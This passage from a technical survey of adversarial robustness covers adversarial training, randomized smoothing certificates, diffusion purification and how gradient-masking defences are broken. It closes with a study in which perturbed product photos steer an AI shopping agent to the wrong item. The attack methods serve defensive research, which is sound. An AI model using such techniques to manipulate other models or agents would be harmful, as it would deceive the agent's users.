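| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.9% / 42.3% | 43.3% / 41.3% |
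| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% / 45.4% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

BETA removes most of the decline at the end of training. With early stopping, however, ten-step BETA and ordinary PGD training are equally robust under APGD, though BETA has slightly higher clean accuracy. BETA also needs 90 gradient computations per image instead of ten, because it takes ten steps for each of nine wrong classes. These results support the view that the attacker's loss contributes to robust overfitting, but they do not show that it is the only cause, since weight averaging gained six points in Pan's benchmark with the attacker's loss unchanged.

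When used to test trained networks, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading networks and was about five times faster. But AutoAttack, the standard test, already includes a targeted attack based on score differences. With the same number of steps, that attack alone was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks. The argument therefore explains why an existing kind of attack works well.

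### The cost of an update and the single-step alternative

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network per update. Each PGD step adds another of each, so training with ten steps takes eleven times as much computation per update. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Training on a one-step attack needs only two forward and two backward passes, which makes it attractive for large networks and datasets.

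Mądry and colleagues report that their network trained on the one-step attack classified 95.1% of one-step images correctly, more than the 90.3% it got on unaltered images, but had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation.

Some later methods start the single step from a random perturbation, while others reuse the perturbation from the previous batch or from the last time the same image came up. These changes help, but training can still collapse. In a run that Pan recorded, a ResNet-18's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the training figures did not show the collapse. Researchers call this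 catastrophic overfitting, as distinct from robust overfitting, which develops gradually and also occurs with multi-step attacks.

The collapse is possible because a single step finds the worst point only if the loss is close to linear over the whole perturbation set. Training can therefore make the one-step attack fail by making the loss more curved, without removing the errors. The two-unit network has a loss curved in this way. Once the loss is curved like this around most images, the attack no longer finds damaging perturbations, and training continues on images that are almost as easy to classify as unaltered ones.

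To see how a network reaches this state, Pan repeated the one-step training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack no longer pointed in the directions that cause errors. Weak attacks also stopped being informative, since accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% as robustness to ten steps disappeared.

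The averaged weights w̄ stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from w̄ to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about 70% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Gradient descent on the training loss does almost nothing to reverse a change that barely affects that loss.

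### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan proposed using the averaged weights as a backup. After each pass through the data, the trainer measures accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images. If this accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the trainer replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. The eight-point threshold separates healthy runs, in which accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, from collapses, which all began with a drop of at least 9.6.

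The reset is part of a larger method whose loss, much like that of TRADES, combines cross-entropy on the unaltered image with penalties on the difference between the network's scores for the unaltered and attacked versions. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best earlier fast method in the benchmark reached 50.10%. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about two hours, compared with just over one hour for Pan's method.

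Four runs is a small sample, and Pan calculates that a method that collapses 53% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing four runs without collapsing. Only one of the four runs needed a reset, but its outcome depended on when the reset happened. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset came one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

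The method also works only if the averaged weights stay robust. With plain one-step training, the average eventually deteriorates too, and resets gave only 38.3% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the benchmark's figure for that method without resets. In another run, the network's robustness collapsed on test images but stayed high on the 1,000 held-out ones, so the reset rule could not have detected the collapse. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method reached 27.15% over four runs, slightly above the 26.90% of PGD training with averaged weights. No run on that dataset triggered a reset, so the improvement came from the loss alone.

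## Randomized smoothing: certifying a classifier after training

Convex relaxations and adversarial training both require training a classifier to be robust. Customers of a commercial image-recognition service can't do that, and the provider may not want to maintain a robust model alongside the ordinary one. Randomized smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged, runs it on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A short proof shows that no sufficiently small perturbation can change that answer. The proof uses only how often each answer occurs, so it applies to a classifier of any size or design, even one whose weights are secret.

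In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Exact verifiers could only handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and relaxations needed new rules for each new kind of layer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% of ImageNet test images against every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the method, but with a looser guarantee.

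### The certified radius

Let f be the existing classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28, while the usual ℓ2 perturbation budget is 0.5. A perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, but the shifted distribution still overlaps heavily with the original, so the vote shares can change only a little, however erratic f is.

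To find out how much they can change, suppose f answers A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. Nothing else about f is known, so we look for the f that loses the most votes for A when the cloud moves. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst f answers A where the ratio is smallest, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics uses the same reasoning to find the best test between two distributions.) The boundary must leave a share p_A of the original cloud on A's side, so it lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The perturbation moves the cloud's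 centre ‖δ‖ towards the boundary, so A keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

By the same argument, a runner-up with share p_B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead while its lower limit exceeds this upper limit, which holds for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes and the runner-up with at most 39%. At length 0.64 both limits reach 50%.

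Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone. The classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with both shares, and a perturbation slightly longer than R changes its smoothed answer. Smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and R equals the distance to its decision boundary. For a neural network, R may be smaller than the true robust radius.

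### Certifying by sampling

No formula gives p_A for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from votes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

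The last step sets p_B to 1 − p_A, its highest possible value. With many classes, this can make the certified radius much smaller than the full formula gives. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

The resulting proof holds with high probability. For each input, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampled noise produces a radius within which g is not robust. Over 10,000 test images, this means at most ten false certificates on average.

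Sampling also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, so the largest radius the procedure can return is about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer for every input. The limit grows slowly with n, from 2.5σ for 1,000 votes to 3.2σ for 10,000 and about 4.3σ for a million.

On one graphics processor, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 votes, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and gave 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 votes. An attacker can make it abstain more often by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than R that brings A's share close to one half. The smoothed classifier's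 answer is still A, but a limited number of votes may not be enough to establish this.

### Making a pretrained classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy copies correctly. Ordinary training includes no images with such heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. This loses much of the advantage of not having to change training.

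*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) kept the classifier fixed and placed a denoiser in front of it. Together they serve as f, so the proof applies unchanged. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. Earlier defences had tried to filter out the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them.

A denoiser trained to minimize the squared distance to the original image may lose details that the classifier relies on. Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the original. This requires gradients through the classifier, so for classifiers with secret weights they used substitute networks during training. The denoisers also worked on the target classifiers. They applied the method to the image-recognition services of Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.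 The table shows certified accuracy on the standard test sets.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no denoiser | 7% | 4% |
| Pretrained, denoiser trained without access to the weights | 45% | 31% |
| Pretrained, denoiser trained with access | 56% | 33% |
| Trained on noisy images | 59% | 52% |

On CIFAR-10 the denoiser nearly closed the gap to a specially trained classifier, but on ImageNet a large gap remained.

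### Diffusion models as denoisers

A better denoiser already existed. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier and trained nothing. (Other defences use diffusion models to clean inputs without a certificate.)

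The only adjustment concerns the scale of the noise. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. The defender picks the step at which

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}=\sigma^2$$

and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and the matching step has α_t = 0.5. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, and the classifier labels the estimate.

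Diffusion models usually generate images in many small steps, adding fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues found that this produces sharper pictures but adds false details, which can make the object look like a different one. The single-pass estimate is blurry but more faithful. A multi-step method without fresh noise raised a classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

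Training on many noise levels explains much of the advantage over earlier denoisers. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, a classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's noise estimate, so the classifier receives images unlike its training data. They fine-tune the classifier on harder versions of these images, made by taking a gradient step on the random noise to raise the classification loss after denoising. This is adversarial training against the denoiser's errors, so the method is no longer pure post-processing.

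The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by ℓ2 radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, no training | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, fine-tuned | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures at every radius, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a standard error of four to five percentage points, so their lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 is not reliable. Their lead at radius 3 is much larger than the sampling error, although the best specially trained smoothed classifier had already reached 23.4% at that radius. At radius 1, even the off-the-shelf system certifies more than twice the share of images that Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt does (22.4%), though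 LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues have the best figures at small radii, 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. They used a classifier pretrained on other images and fine-tuned on denoised ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best figures at larger radii, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0.

### The accuracy lost to noise

A larger radius requires more noise, which also hides the object in the picture. Carlini and colleagues measured the trade-off on ImageNet with a classifier that gets 88.6% of ordinary images right.

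| Noise | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Published comparisons, including the previous table, usually report accuracy at each radius using the best σ for that radius, so no single system achieves the whole row. A user who wants protection up to radius 2 must use σ = 1 on every image, which gives 60.0% clean accuracy and 50.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

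The zeros come from the sampling limit. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 votes on ImageNet, which allow a radius of at most 3.2σ at α = 0.001, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. The same limit affects the last column, because certifying radius 3 with σ = 1 requires a lower bound on p_A above 99.87%, so at most three of the 10,000 votes can go to other classes. More votes would certify some more images there but would not recover the clean accuracy.

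*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes the trade-off as steep and notes that smoothing can certify only against small attacks. It proposes replacing the single denoising pass with many guided steps that adapt to the input, while keeping a rigorous guarantee.

### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞

The radius is a Euclidean (ℓ2) length, but the most common budget limits the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞). A perturbation that changes all d values by ε has length ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.64/55.4 ≈ 0.0116, or about 3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 requires R = 1.74. With p_A = 0.9, σ would have to be 1.36, which exceeds the whole brightness range. With σ = 0.5, p_A would have to be 0.9997.

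Gaussian noise is a natural choice for ℓ2, so a different distribution might seem better for ℓ∞. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that changing the distribution cannot remove the problem. If the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise, no smoothing scheme can certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓp radius of order

$$\min\big(1,\;d^{\,1/p-1/2}\big)$$

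The theorem's bound on the certified radius does not shrink with the dimension d for ℓ2, but it falls as 1/√d for ℓ∞. It holds for every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. In related work the same year, Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, noise that provides ℓp robustness for any p above 2 must be large in each component. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for certain families of distributions, the certified radius for ℓ∞ must shrink as d grows. A certificate that uses more than the label probabilities could still exceed the theorem's bound.

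For the ℓ1 norm, which has no such barrier, Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 from 26% to 42% by replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise. Training the classifier to give stable predictions under noise raised the accuracy further, to 48%.

Higher resolution makes the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ worse, but it also allows more noise. A 224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so even an ℓ2 radius of 3 guarantees less than 2/255 per value. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of the photograph gives a 56-pixel image with a quarter of the noise. The larger image can therefore tolerate about four times the σ that a 56-pixel image can, as Cohen and colleagues observed. R and √d both grow by about a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays about the same.

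For small ℓ∞ budgets, smoothing is competitive despite the barrier. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 covers it. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned system therefore certifies at least 65.5% of test images at 2/255, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best interval-trained network in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison certified 64.5%, with 79.9% clean accuracy. Extra training images explain only part of the difference in clean accuracy, because a version of the smoothed system trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 85.9%, while certifying 63.8%. The interval-trained network has a deterministic certificate and classifies with a single run, whereas the smoothed system needs 100,000 runs per certificate. These take about two minutes per image at the measured 825 noisy copies per second.

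### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer votes. If 90% of the votes go to A and σ = 0.5, 100,000 votes certify a radius of about 0.63, and 1,000 votes still certify about 0.55. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives scaling laws for this effect and finds that one hundredth to one thousandth of the usual number of votes often suffices with little loss.

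Seferis and colleagues use the savings to certify models that answer questions about images in text. Two differently worded answers would count as separate classes, so a second model, the oracle, sorts the answers into groups such as "harmful" and "harmless" before the vote. The researchers also correct for the oracle's mistakes. If it errs at rate e in both directions and a share q of its verdicts are "harmless", the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). This correction can be wrong if its assumptions fail, for example if the two error rates differ. An oracle that passes 20% of harmful answers and never rejects a harmless one would label 52% of answers harmless when only 40% are. The ordinary certificate still applies to the model and oracle together, but it guarantees only that the oracle's majority verdict is stable.

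In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) draw the votes without running the network on noisy copies of the input. They treat the network as approximately linear around the input, calculate how noise would spread its output scores, and sample the votes from a simple distribution fitted to those scores. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi and higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, without training on noisy images.

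Lin and colleagues describe their guarantee as formal, but its confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not the error of the linear approximation, which can be large because the noise is large. For example, for the one-input network with margin 1.5 − |x|, the linear approximation at x = 0.1 is 1.5 − x, which misses the errors below x = −1.5. With σ = 2, the approximation gives the correct class 76% of the votes and a radius of 1.4. The true share is only 55%, and the smoothed answer changes at a distance of about 0.83.

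Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give a weaker but still valid guarantee. A simple rule approves an input if, for example, the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using unlabelled clean images so that, on average, the rule approves at most 5% of future inputs despite a perturbation having changed their label. To allow for the attack, the limit on clean images must be stricter than 5%. With σ = 0.5 and perturbations up to 0.14, the smoothing formula lowers it to Φ(−1.64 − 0.28), or about 2.7%.

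On ImageNet at this small radius, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, counting both correct and incorrect predictions, with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The new rule approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of which were votes on the label. Using the full certificate whenever the rule rejected an image raised the share to 72.4% but required an average of 829 runs per image.

The weaker guarantee matters most when an attacker can choose the targets. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so up to 9% of the 56.1% that the rule approves could have a changed label. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not hold separately for each class or group of inputs, so the failures may be concentrated in one of them.

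### Discarding noisy copies

Discarding noisy copies that look unrealistic or that the classifier is unsure about often raises the winning share among the rest, but putting that share into the formula can give a false radius. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains why. Suppose a filter keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those vote for A. The proof applies to the event that a copy is kept and votes for A, which has a probability of only 9%. The share among the kept copies also depends on how many copies the filter keeps, and that number can change when the input moves.

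The simplest counterexample uses a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which the classifier labels 0, and values above 1, which it labels 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the two labels tie at an input of 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues proved that σ and the vote shares among kept copies are not enough to guarantee any positive radius, because a filter can always place the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

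Dividing by the number of all copies, including the discarded ones, corrects the radius. In the example, 18.4% of all copies are kept with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1, so the usual formula gives exactly 0.1. The correction needs no extra runs of the network and leaves the filtered classifier's answers unchanged, but the radius can be much smaller than the one computed from shares of the kept copies alone.

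Khilji and colleagues proved that the usual formula remains valid when applied to the shares among kept copies if the kept inputs form a convex set, such as the set of images whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The two separate intervals above do not form a convex set. For some non-convex filters, a bound on how widely the kept copies spread also gives a valid radius, and on a trained image classifier this certified more images than counting all copies. A confidence filter from a published defence met neither condition, and Khilji and colleagues found perturbations within its claimed radii that changed the label.

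## Purifying inputs and modifying trained networks

Randomized smoothing needs heavy noise and thousands of runs of the network to certify one image. Other post-processing methods don't certify robustness, which lets them work with less noise, a single run or a small change inside the network. Researchers judge these methods by the network's accuracy under attack.

Like smoothing, these methods don't require the defender to retrain the classifier. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that adversarially trained networks often do poorly against kinds of attack they weren't trained on, so defenders may have to retrain them when new attacks appear. A separate component in front of the classifier is not tied to one attack. In principle, it also adds to any robustness the classifier already has, so a defender could combine it with adversarial training.

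### Why early input transformations failed

The first defences of this kind passed each image through a simple filter such as JPEG compression. Compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and the defences' designers hoped this would include the perturbation. Early test results looked good, but in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many such defences only hid the gradients that attacks follow and did not remove the errors.

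Rounding, which JPEG relies on, is enough to hide a gradient. Suppose a classifier with one input has the margin 0.45 − x, and the defence first rounds x to the nearest tenth. At x = 0.42 the rounded value is 0.4 and the margin is 0.05, so the answer is right. A tiny change in x leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet at x = 0.46 the rounded value is 0.5 and the margin is −0.05, so the answer is wrong. The undefended classifier also errs as soon as x exceeds 0.45, so rounding removes no errors here.

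Attackers get around this by approximating the gradient. They run the real defence when they compute the classifier's output, but replace it with a smooth function when they compute the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. In the example, the margin then has a gradient of −1, so the attack raises x and finds the error. If the defence changes images a lot, the attacker can train a second network to imitate it and use that network's gradients.

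In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice matters. They placed a learned compression model called Hyperprior in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked the pair at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| PGD with the compression model's own gradients | 78.8% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the compression | 48.8% |
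| PGD with the identity in place of the compression gradient | 10.9% |
| PGD with gradients from an imitation network | 1.0% |

The defence in the second row probably appears perfectly robust only because its gradients are hidden. An attacker who ignored the defence did much better than one who followed its gradients, which is a typical sign of this problem. When Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random numbers, the accuracy stayed about the same, so the gradients had given the attack no useful information.

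Randomness causes a related problem. If a defence draws fresh noise ξ each time it transforms an image, a gradient computed for one draw may point the wrong way for the next. The standard remedy is to average over K draws,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(\theta,\,T_{\xi_k}(x),\,y\big)$$

where T_ξ is the transformation with noise ξ. The attack then looks for a perturbation that raises the loss on average. Each attack step takes K times as much computation, which is a serious obstacle when the defence itself is slow.

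### Purification with diffusion models

Purification replaces the simple filter with a generative model that has learned what natural images look like. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen level.
2. Run a diffusion model backwards from that level, removing a little noise at each of many steps.
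3. Classify the resulting image.

DiffPure adds noise to mask the perturbation. As the noise level rises, noisy versions of attacked images become harder to tell apart from noisy versions of clean ones. More noise also hides more of the object, as it does in smoothing. Unlike smoothing, DiffPure does not take a vote over many noisy copies, and it gives no robustness guarantee.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, comparable to adversarial training at the time. They did not compute exact gradients, because backpropagating through the purifier's many steps takes a lot of memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes three later evaluations that found lower accuracy. Lee and Kim attacked the purifier using PGD with full gradients, averaged over the noise, and estimated its robust accuracy at 46.84%. A second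 group estimated 45.83%. A third gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use, and accuracy fell to 16.8%.

Liu and Wei ran their own tests with both kinds of attacker. The CIFAR-10 attacks use PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet attacks use the identity approximation with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Noise unknown, one draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
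| Noise unknown, averaged over draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Noise known | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The ImageNet figures may be too high, because a diffusion purifier changes images so much that the identity is a poor stand-in for it.

Liu and Wei regard the last row as the purifier's real robustness and attribute the rest to hidden gradients. That is a little harsh, because a deployed system can keep its noise secret. If the attacker must choose a perturbation before the purifier draws its noise, that perturbation can't succeed more often than perturbations tailored to each draw, so robust accuracy is at least as high with secret noise as with known noise. But the protection is weak if the attacker can try again. An image that fools the classifier on 40% of draws has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

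The accuracy figures for unknown noise may also fall further. Liu and Wei found that perturbations tailored to two different noise draws were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the perturbation tailored to the tested draw to only 0.17. They predict that attacks that match this perturbation more closely, perhaps by averaging over many more draws, would lower the measured accuracy.

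### What diffusion purifiers do to a perturbation

Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows the noise. Liu and Wei found that the diffusion model moves attacked images further from the originals, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that it restores them. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to a pixel value grew from 0.031 to 0.316, about a third of the brightness range.

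Most of this displacement comes from the purifier's own noise, and a random displacement rarely harms a classifier. The attacker's contribution is the difference between the purified attacked image and the purified clean image under the same noise. Liu and Wei found that this difference is smaller than the one before purification. With the noise fixed, purification reduced the radius of a neighbourhood around an image from 1.00 to 0.24.

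The shrinkage occurs because each reverse step moves the image towards more probable ones. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance σ² along some direction. A step of size h then multiplies a perturbation in that direction by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

With h = 0.01, a perturbation keeps 99% of its size in directions where σ² = 1 and only half where σ² = 0.02. Natural images vary widely in a few directions and very little in most others, so most of a typical perturbation shrinks quickly, but a perturbation that resembles the natural variation between images survives.

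This explanation can also be used to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the unprotected classifier on each image, then counted the images for which the attack budget, once shrunk by the purifier, would be too small. For the standard purifier, they predicted 26.0% accuracy and measured 23.7% with known noise. For a version whose reverse steps add no fresh noise, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. A third version skipped the initial noise and ran only the reverse steps. It shrank perturbations the most and was the most robust, at 34.9% (against a prediction of 40.9%), with slightly higher clean accuracy than the standard purifier. This suggests that masking the perturbation with noise is not the main source of robustness, since leaving out the initial noise did not reduce it.

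Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless get their results by adding much more noise. To keep the object recognizable, they also pull the image towards a random point at a limited distance from the input during most of the reverse steps. They stop before the last steps because the input may be an attacked image, and pulling for longer could bring the perturbation back. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack and a computation time of about one second per image, compared with 47 seconds for the best earlier purifier.

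They call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but an adversarially trained network had already reached 59.56% on the same benchmark. They also say their method does not depend on hidden gradients, but they conjecture that the extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of the gain is the kind that disappeared when Liu and Wei tested with known noise.

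*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies inputs with a masked autoencoder instead of a diffusion model. This network hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Perturbations disturb its estimates of which parts belong together and make its reconstructions much worse. The method adjusts the input until those estimates recover, so it must solve an optimization problem for every image and does not qualify for RobustBench.

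### Compression with realistic output

Hyperprior lost its robustness under a well-chosen attack, but some other compression models are more robust. Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realism, meaning how closely a model's output resembles natural images. A realistic model replaces discarded detail with plausible generated detail, such as a new texture for the leaves of a tree, instead of leaving blurred patches.

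One of the models tested, CRDR, has a realism setting, so low and high realism can be compared directly. Under 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, accuracy at 4/255 was 7.68% with low realism and 19.22% with high realism. Part of this gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 46.1% with low realism and 62.0% with high realism. But the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%. At 16/255 both versions failed almost completely, with accuracies of 0.26% for low realism and 1.30% for high realism.

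Räber and colleagues argue that realism does more than hide gradients, because the loss around attacked images was about equally rough at both settings. But it was about six times as rough as for the classifier alone, so both settings may still hide gradients to some extent. At 4/255, the realistic version kept 36.1% under a ten-step attack but only 20.8% under a 100-step attack. The ten-step figure is slightly higher than the 33.2% that Räber and colleagues list for an adversarially trained network, also under a ten-step attack.

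It is less certain why realism helps. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic output stays within the range of images the classifier was trained on, and that the invented detail covers the perturbation. Liu and Wei tested a similar idea on diffusion purifiers, using a standard measure of how closely the purified images as a group match clean ones. Closer matches were not consistently associated with higher robustness.

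The same study weakens the case for adding a purifier to a network that is already robust. Räber and colleagues put the realistic version of CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Attackers who prepare for a purifier

Keeping the choice of purifier secret seems to offer little protection. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion purifier and tried the resulting images on other purifiers in front of the same classifier, including filters, compression models and other diffusion models. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255, even though they were made without access to those purifiers. Switching at random between purifiers would therefore offer little protection too.

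Purifiers may still be useful against attackers who have not prepared for them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this on an AI agent that reads a shop's web page and picks one of five products. The attacker could try to make the agent choose one wrong product by changing its photo by up to 64/255, which is clearly visible. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

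| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

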